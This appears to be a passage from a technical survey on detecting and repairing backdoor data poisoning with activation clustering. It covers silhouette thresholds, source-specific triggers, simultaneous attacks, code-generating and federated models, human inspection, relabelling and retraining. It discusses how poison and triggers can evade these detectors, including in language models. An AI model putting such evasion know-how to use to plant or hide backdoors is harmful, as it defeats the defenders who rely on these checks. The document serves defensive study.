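In the wide ResNet, k-means isolated most of the poisoned images, while in the other three networks it often split the clean images between clusters. In two-dimensional plots, the poisoned images form a separate group in the wide ResNet but mostly blend in with the clean ones in the compact ResNet and MobileNetV2. The compact ResNet was only about one percentage point less accurate on clean test images, so the defender would have seen no warning in its ordinary performance.

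Xiang and colleagues suggest that k-means splits a class into its natural subgroups, rather than into poisoned and clean examples, when the poison lies close to the class. Chen and colleagues had tested mixed classes and seen no such problem, but their poison lay much further away.

A defender can take advantage of this by training a wide network for clustering and a small one for deployment, which requires only extra computing time. But one good result with one wide network is weak evidence for a general rule.

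In the wide ResNet, poison was easier to isolate when it came from nine source classes than from one, although images from more classes might be expected to scatter. With nine source classes, all six attacks had false positive rates of 0.4% or less, while with a single source class three of the six had rates between 14% and 29%. This may be because the trigger is the only thing that images from nine classes have in common, which pushes the network to rely on it. Results from Tang and colleagues on traffic signs fit this idea. The trigger worked on 54.6% of signs from all classes when the poison came from one class, and on 95.8% when it came from ten. The ten-class attack also used ten times as many poisoned images, but using that many from a single class raised the rate only to 67.1%.

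### Good clusters and a bad threshold

On the wide ResNet, the silhouette test missed more than half of the 18 attacks, even though the clusters were mostly cleanly split.

Xiang and colleagues set the threshold for each network just high enough to avoid false alarms on clean data. The thresholds were 0.52 for the wide ResNet, 0.29 for the compact one, 0.24 for DenseNet and 0.23 for MobileNetV2. Thresholds in the range Chen and colleagues suggest, 0.10 to 0.15, would have produced false alarms on all four. Part of the reason must be that Xiang and colleagues used plain PCA, which tends to give higher scores than whitening does.

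Even with the same architecture and dataset, the scores varied between training runs. Six wide ResNets trained on clean CIFAR-10 had maximum scores of 0.35, 0.36, 0.37, 0.42, 0.51 and 0.51. A defender who trained only the first might have chosen a threshold of 0.36 and then had false alarms with four of the other five.

The size rule might have done better here, since the isolated poison made up only about a tenth of the class. Xiang and colleagues didn't try it, because it depends on an assumption about how much the attacker has poisoned. The rule caught most of the poison in Tamang's CIFAR-10 tests at a similar α, though the trigger in those tests was more visible.

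Which detector works better also depends on the network. Cluster impurity did much better than activation clustering on the single-pixel attack, but it detected none of the attacks in the wide ResNet, MobileNetV2 or DenseNet. These networks produce so many activations per image that its statistical criterion always selected a single cluster per class, so it never separated the poison. In the compact ResNet, it worked on most attacks. A comparison on one network is therefore weak evidence of which of the two methods to use on another.

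### Triggers that work on one source class

Tang and colleagues also studied backdoors that, unlike ordinary ones, work only when the trigger appears on images from one chosen source class. The training data include images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network's output has to depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger. In one of their traffic-sign networks, the trigger worked on 98% of images from the source class and 4.7% of those from other classes.

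They trained 1,376 networks on German traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each kind of trigger, varying the target class, the trigger and its position. They then asked how many clean classes the silhouette test would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% or 99% of the target classes:

| Dataset | Target classes caught | Clean classes flagged, ordinary trigger | Clean classes flagged, source-specific trigger |
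|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 95% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0% | 47.8% |

At the 95% setting, a defender would have about 33 false alarms for each poisoned class on a dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign, and about two on CIFAR-10.

Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to overlapping clusters, and they are probably right. In their two-dimensional plots, poisoned and clean images form separate groups under an ordinary trigger but mix under a source-specific one. However, the plots leave out most of the dimensions that k-means uses, and they don't report how much poison ended up in each cluster. A low silhouette score alone would not show that the clusters overlap, because heavy poisoning lowers the score even when the clusters are pure. On the traffic signs, 800 poisoned images made up nearly half of an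 average target class. Still, heavy poisoning is the less likely explanation, because the ordinary trigger was easy to detect in the same kind of experiment and the source-specific poison made up only about a sixth of the class on CIFAR-10.

Later work suggests that source-specific triggers don't always defeat the method. Guo and colleagues found such an attack on CIFAR-10 easy to detect when α was large enough. In *PiDAn*, the comparison discussed next, source-specific triggers were barely harder to detect than ordinary ones. However, attackers who know the defence can deliberately make the poisoned and clean groups overlap, a limitation described in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation.

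### Larger photographs

*PiDAn* moves from images of 32 by 32 pixels to ImageNet photographs. The experiments cover 20 ImageNet classes of 800 images each and use AlexNet, a network with 4,096 activations in its last hidden layer. The trigger is a square of 30 by 30 pixels whose position varies from image to image. The silhouette test did badly on these attacks, as an earlier section described. The paper also measures the clusters separately, assuming that the defender already knows the target class:

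| Dataset and trigger | Poison caught | Clean target images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 80.3% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet, source-specific | 74.9% | 11.5% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 71.4% | 14.0% |
| Traffic signs, source-specific | 82.9% | 16.5% |

The clusters were imperfect but useful, yet the silhouette test did not reliably distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones. It did hardly any better with the source-specific trigger than with the ordinary one. At a threshold of 0.12, it flagged 10% of the poisoned ImageNet classes and 21.6% of the clean ones. Clean and poisoned classes both scored between 0.08 and 0.14.

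Judging these clusters by size might have worked better. With the ordinary trigger on ImageNet, the average cluster would have held about 321 poisoned and 59 clean images, or 32% of the class, just under the usual 35% size limit. That limit might also have flagged clean classes, but *PiDAn* doesn't report their cluster sizes.

Exclusionary reclassification looks less promising. About 79 of the 400 poisoned images would have stayed in the training set. The paper reports that 40 poisoned images per class were enough for a success rate of around 65% on ImageNet, so the new network would probably have learned the backdoor again and the cluster would have passed as clean. These are averages over ten attacks, though, and individual clusters may have been much better or worse.

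*PiDAn* also tested Tang and colleagues' detector, which uses a small set of clean data to learn how images normally vary within a class. The detector had the opposite strengths. With the ordinary trigger on ImageNet, it flagged every poisoned class and only 4.2% of the clean ones, but within the poisoned classes it caught just 65.8% of the poisoned images and flagged 32.6% of the clean ones. A defender with some clean data might therefore do better by finding the target class with that detector and splitting it with k-means, though the paper didn't test this combination.

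Tang and colleagues and *PiDAn* report conflicting results on German traffic signs. Tang and colleagues could catch 95% of the poisoned classes with no false alarms when the trigger was ordinary. In *PiDAn*, catching all of them meant flagging more than half of the clean classes. Both papers used a network with six convolutional and two dense layers, and 800 poisoned images per attack. Tang and colleagues made every class the target in turn, while *PiDAn* covers three targets and uses a different trigger, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. Both groups also had to choose details that the original description of activation clustering leaves open, such as how long to train. A single published detection rate for the method is hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

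### Several attacks at once

All of these tests involve one attack at a time, but data scraped from the web could contain poison from several attackers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs with up to seven attacks in the same dataset, each with its own target class. They ran activation clustering with the silhouette test and default settings, removed the examples it flagged and retrained the network.

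The table covers the five dirty-label triggers they used on both datasets. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first without a defence and then after activation clustering.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with the others | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 92.9 → 86.9 | 91.6 → 92.6 | 90.4 → 0.2 | 93.2 → 95.0 |
| Single pixel | 67.1 → 54.6 | 35.0 → 49.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 93.1 → 94.3 |
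| Random noise over the image | 100.0 → 99.9 | 99.3 → 99.4 | 98.5 → 97.3 | 99.7 → 97.1 |
| Faint dimple pattern | 99.9 → 99.9 | 96.7 → 99.2 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0 → 0.6 | 100.0 → 99.8 | 99.7 → 98.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

On their own, nine of these ten attacks worked, and activation clustering stopped two of them. With all the attacks present, it stopped none.

It isn't clear why an attack should be harder to detect when combined with others. The method examines each class separately, and every attack had a different target, so α in each class should have stayed roughly the same. Having many target classes isn't an obstacle in itself, since Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten digits in their main experiment. But they used the same trigger throughout, while this network had to learn several, which may have changed its activations. The two successes may also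 have been due to chance, with the score happening to exceed the threshold in those training runs.

Alex and colleagues don't report the clusters or their scores, so their results don't show directly whether the clustering or the silhouette test failed. On CIFAR-10, the spectral method of Tran and colleagues reduced the random-noise attack to 1.8% and the dimple attack to 1.9% when each was used alone, while activation clustering left both at 99.9%. The spectral method also works on the last hidden layer, so the poison must have left a clear trace there. Either k-means failed to separate the poison from the clean examples, or it did separate them and the silhouette test still judged the classes clean. The comparison favors the spectral method, because it always removes 15% of the data and doesn't have to decide which classes are poisoned.

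With all attacks present, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images was 91.8% both after activation clustering and without a defence. This suggests the test flagged few classes, since removing two fifths of the examples in several clean classes would probably have reduced accuracy.

### Networks whose outputs are not classes

A network that writes program code produces a sequence of symbols, and its training examples have no class labels to sort the activations by. The defender therefore has to change several steps of the method.

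The simplest solution is to put all the examples in one group, but this gives up the advantage of examining classes separately. In the earlier example of ten equal classes with 1% of the dataset poisoned, α would fall from about 9% to 1%, and the distance required for k-means to separate the poison would rise from about 2.8 to 8 times the spread of the data. Souly and colleagues poisoned 0.00016% of their largest language model's training text, for which the same formula gives a distance of about 630 times the spread. Grouping the examples by task or by similar outputs could raise the poisoned share, as long as the poison ends up in one group.

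The defender also needs one point per example to cluster, but a code generator produces a separate set of activations for every symbol. Averaging them is easy but can hide the trigger. If the trigger changes the activations for only five of 200 symbols, the average moves a fortieth as far as the activations for those five.

Fixing the number of clusters at two is also riskier here. A collection of code may contain several programming languages and both short and long functions, and k-means could easily split the examples by language or length. Agglomerative clustering, an alternative, starts with every example as its own cluster and merges the two closest clusters until the chosen number remains. Depending on how it measures the distance between clusters, it can keep a small, remote group intact where k-means would split the main group in half. But it can also end with a few harmless outliers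 in one cluster and everything else in the other.

Cluster size and silhouette score need no labels, so they can be used unchanged on a model that writes code. Exclusionary reclassification needs labels because it counts how many of the removed examples a model trained without them assigns to their own label. The defender would instead have to check whether that model still writes the suspicious code, which requires a way to recognise that code.

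In federated learning, many devices train one network together, each on its own data, and send only their updates to a central server. The network can still output classes, but the server has no examples to cluster, so each device has to inspect its own. Small local datasets make the splits noisier, and running the check on thousands of devices creates many chances for a false alarm. A strict threshold, such as the silhouette score of 0.9 that *FL-PBM* requires, reduces that risk but misses poison that is less distinct. An attacker who controls a device can skip the inspection, so the server needs a second detector that examines the updates.

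## Inspecting a flagged cluster and repairing the model

A flagged cluster may contain poison, a harmless subgroup or labelling mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person check the cluster before acting on it, and propose summaries that are quicker to read than hundreds of separate examples.

### Mosaics, averages and topic lists

For images, the simplest summary is a mosaic of small copies of all the cluster's images. The mosaic of one speed-limit cluster showed stop signs with a Post-it-like patch, which made it obvious that the cluster was poisoned. The *visualize_clusters* function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox makes these mosaics.

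The defender can also average the cluster's images pixel by pixel. For the digit 0, one cluster averaged to a 0 and the other to a 9. Averaging n images shrinks the random differences between them by a factor of about √n, but a trigger in a fixed position keeps its full strength. The method suits centred digits better than photographs, which tend to average to a blur. A patch whose position varies, like the one in *PiDAn*, also fades.

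For texts, Chen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds groups of words ("topics") that tend to occur in the same documents. They first reduced words to their stems and filtered out words that were common across the whole collection. For the two clusters of film reviews labelled negative, the topics were:

| Cluster | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|
| 4,798 reviews | little, get, feel, stori, enough, minut | bad, good, stori, never, point, dull |
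| 479 reviews | travelerthehors, good, fun, stori, feel | travelerthehors, funni, well, man, stori, ever |

The trigger is listed first in both topics of the smaller cluster. "Good" is a weak clue, since it also appears in the larger cluster, but "fun" and "funni" are odd words for negative reviews. In one of the 479 reviews, the reviewer calls the film the best indie of the year so far, which confirms that the review's negative label is false.

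Inspection can also reveal the trigger. A defender who has seen "travelerthehorse" can search every review for it and find any poison the clustering missed. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to notice in a topic list, though the praise would still look out of place.

### How well people recognise poison

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (Zeng et al., 2022) tested 48 professional annotators on 16 kinds of poisoning. Each annotator checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. They missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 11% when the attacker had changed both image and label. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. When the poisoned images had correct labels, the annotators missed more than 86% of them, little better than guessing.

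Judging a whole cluster is easier than judging single images. If 90% of a cluster is dirty-label poison, an annotator with these error rates would flag about 16 of 20 randomly chosen images, compared with about two from a clean cluster. If the poison is clean-label, the annotator would flag fewer than three, which is hard to distinguish from the result for a clean cluster. A mosaic might help because a pattern is easier to notice when it repeats across many images.

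### Deleting or relabelling

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to repair the model once the defender is sure that a cluster is poisoned. The first is to delete the cluster and train a new network. The second is to relabel the cluster's examples with their source class and continue training the existing network on them. The defender can identify the source class from the mosaic or infer it by exclusionary reclassification.

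In a test on MNIST with 33% poison, training on the relabelled digits converged after 14 epochs, while training from scratch on the full dataset took 80. Each of those 14 epochs was also shorter because it covered only the poisoned third of the data, so relabelling took roughly a seventeenth of the computation of training from scratch.

On test data that combined clean and poisoned digits, the error rate for each digit fell from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%. The initial rates are consistent with a third of the test images having the trigger and the backdoor nearly always working. If a third did have the trigger, and all the remaining errors on the worst digit were on those images, the backdoor would still work on about 5% of them. Chen and colleagues don't report error rates separately for clean and triggered images, or for a network retrained after deletion.

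Besides being faster than deletion, relabelling adds examples that train the network to ignore the trigger, rather than only removing the ones that trained it to respond. However, the MNIST experiment was a favourable case because every digit was a source class, so the relabelled images covered all ten labels. After an attack on stop signs alone, every relabelled image would be a stop sign, and a network that continued training only on those might start to classify other signs as stop signs. Mixing in the rest of the training set should prevent this, but it also brings back any poison that the clustering missed.

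Relabelling is also riskier than deletion when the cluster mixes poisoned and clean examples. In one attack in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, 500 car images with a faint chessboard pattern were labelled "truck". In the compact ResNet, activation clustering put 153 of them in the flagged cluster with 2,250 real trucks. Deleting that cluster would remove the real trucks from the training set, but relabelling it would train the network to classify them as cars.

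### Relabelling in IBM's toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has two functions for this repair. The defender gives *relabel_poison_ground_truth* the mislabelled examples and their correct labels. By default, it trains on 70% of them and tests on the rest. After every ten epochs, it checks how often the backdoor still works, and it stops when that rate is at most 1% or after 50 epochs. The other function, *relabel_poison_cross_validation*, has the same limits but divides the examples into ten parts and tests on each in turn, training on the others.

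The held-back examples let the defender estimate the attack success rate without a separate copy of the trigger, although the threat model seemed to rule this out. The estimate is rough if there are few examples. With 450 relabelled images, the first function tests on 135, and even if the backdoor fails on all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 2.2% at 95% confidence.

A network that was never poisoned can also exceed a 1% tolerance. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on correct CIFAR-10 labels and found that it classified 6.1% of dogs with a trigger as cats because the two look alike. For trucks and deer, the rate was 0.1%. A defender should therefore choose the tolerance based on the pair of classes.

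### What fifty missed images can do

Suppose a class contains 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples, and the defender deletes 90% of the poisoned ones. The remaining 50 make up about 1% of the class, or 0.1% of a dataset with ten classes of equal size. Retraining from scratch on this data removes the backdoor only if 50 poisoned examples are too few to plant it again.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reports retraining results for classes of exactly this size. Its table covers the six attacks with one source class. Before any defence, these attacks succeeded 86% to 99.5% of the time. The defender knew the target class and deleted the cluster that activation clustering flagged.

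| Trigger | Wide ResNet: poison missed | Attack success after retraining | Compact ResNet: poison missed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 58 | 26.7% | 347 | 99.3% |
| Grid of brighter pixels | 7 | 0% | 20 | 0.3% |
| Small cross | 84 | 92.7% | 91 | 80.6% |
| Small square | 34 | 0.3% | 39 | 0.4% |
| Four altered pixels | 107 | 5.5% | 202 | 32.5% |
| L shape | 53 | 7.0% | 55 | 0.7% |

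With 53 to 58 poisoned images left, about as many as in the example, attack success ranged from 0.7% to 26.7%. The trigger matters as much as the number of images. In the wide ResNet, 84 images with a cross kept the backdoor almost fully effective, while 107 with four altered pixels left it mostly ineffective. Fewer than 40 leftover images were harmless in all these attacks, but that isn't a safe limit in general, since 40 missed images still gave a success rate of 55.4% when the images with the cross came from nine source classes.

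A backdoor is easier to remove when planting it takes many poisoned images. In one attack by Tran and colleagues, 250 poisoned images produced a success rate of only 74.2%. Their filter missed 57 of them, but the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With Tamang's chest X-rays, by contrast, 47 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor.

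In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) varied the share of poisoned images that the defender finds. They planted 500 images marked with a few white pixels in CIFAR-10, deleted between 10% and 100% of them, and retrained. Retraining brought no improvement unless more than 80% had been found, so about 100 leftover images did as much damage as 500.

High detection rates can therefore be misleading. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) counts a detector as successful if it finds more than 80% of the poison, but as a complete defence only if attack success falls below 20%. On the small cross in the wide ResNet, activation clustering finds 83.2% of the poison, but attack success remains well above 20%.

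Running activation clustering again on the filtered data would probably not find the remaining poisoned examples, because rarer poison has to lie further from the clean examples to be detected. When the poisoned fraction α falls from 9.1% to 1%, the required distance nearly triples. The missed examples may also have been the closest to the clean ones already.

### Repairs that need only part of the poison

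Goel and colleagues also tested selective synaptic dampening, which changes the trained network directly. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the identified poison than for the rest of the data. This removed the backdoor even when the defender had found only 10% of the poison, presumably because a few weights connect the trigger to the target class. But accuracy on other images dropped by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100.

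In those experiments, the identified examples were a random sample of the poison and included no clean examples. A k-means cluster is likely to contain the poison that is easiest to separate, often with some clean examples, so the method might do worse after activation clustering.

### The cost of deleting clean examples

Deleting more data catches more poison but removes more clean examples. Dey and Islam measured this loss for FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. It gives false labels to 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, chosen so that the network learns a trigger that none of the images contains. They adapted activation clustering to remove a fixed share of every class. To catch 90% of the poison, it had to delete 8,630 clean images when the attack aimed to make the network classify trucks as deer, and 23,617 when it aimed to make the network classify dogs as cats.

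In the truck attack, networks were also retrained after two other detectors had deleted images. Clean accuracy was 90.9% after one detector deleted 10,000 images and 92.2% after the other deleted 2,981, which is close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. The difference between the two detectors' results may partly reflect which false labels each one missed.

In the chessboard attack on the compact ResNet, deleting 2,250 of the 5,000 real truck images lowered overall accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.3%. If the whole drop came from trucks, accuracy on that class fell by five percentage points. A defender should therefore check each class separately after a repair.

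A better detection score doesn't guarantee a better repair. In the dog attack, Dey and Islam compared two detectors that each deleted 2,728 images. The one with the slightly higher AUC, 0.959 against 0.951, left an attack success rate of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the other. AUC measures how well a detector ranks all the examples, but only the top-ranked ones are deleted.

### When only the labels or only the images are wrong

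Relabelling seems the natural repair for an attack like FLIP, because the images are intact and deleting them would waste good data. A mosaic would show trucks in the deer class, and a person could correct their labels. The toolbox's check for a surviving backdoor would be of little use here, because none of the held-back images contains the trigger. It would only measure whether the network now recognises trucks.

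Relabelling doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images already have the correct label. For example, a picture of a bird with a wave pattern added is still correctly labelled as a bird. The defender can delete the poisoned images, but in some of the attacks described earlier, that would remove half of the class.

Even a few confirmed cases of clean-label poison can help find the rest. The method in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) requires a small set of images, some clean and some poisoned, that an expert has verified. It compares every other training image with this set, using a network trained on separate data. In three kinds of clean-label attack without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.
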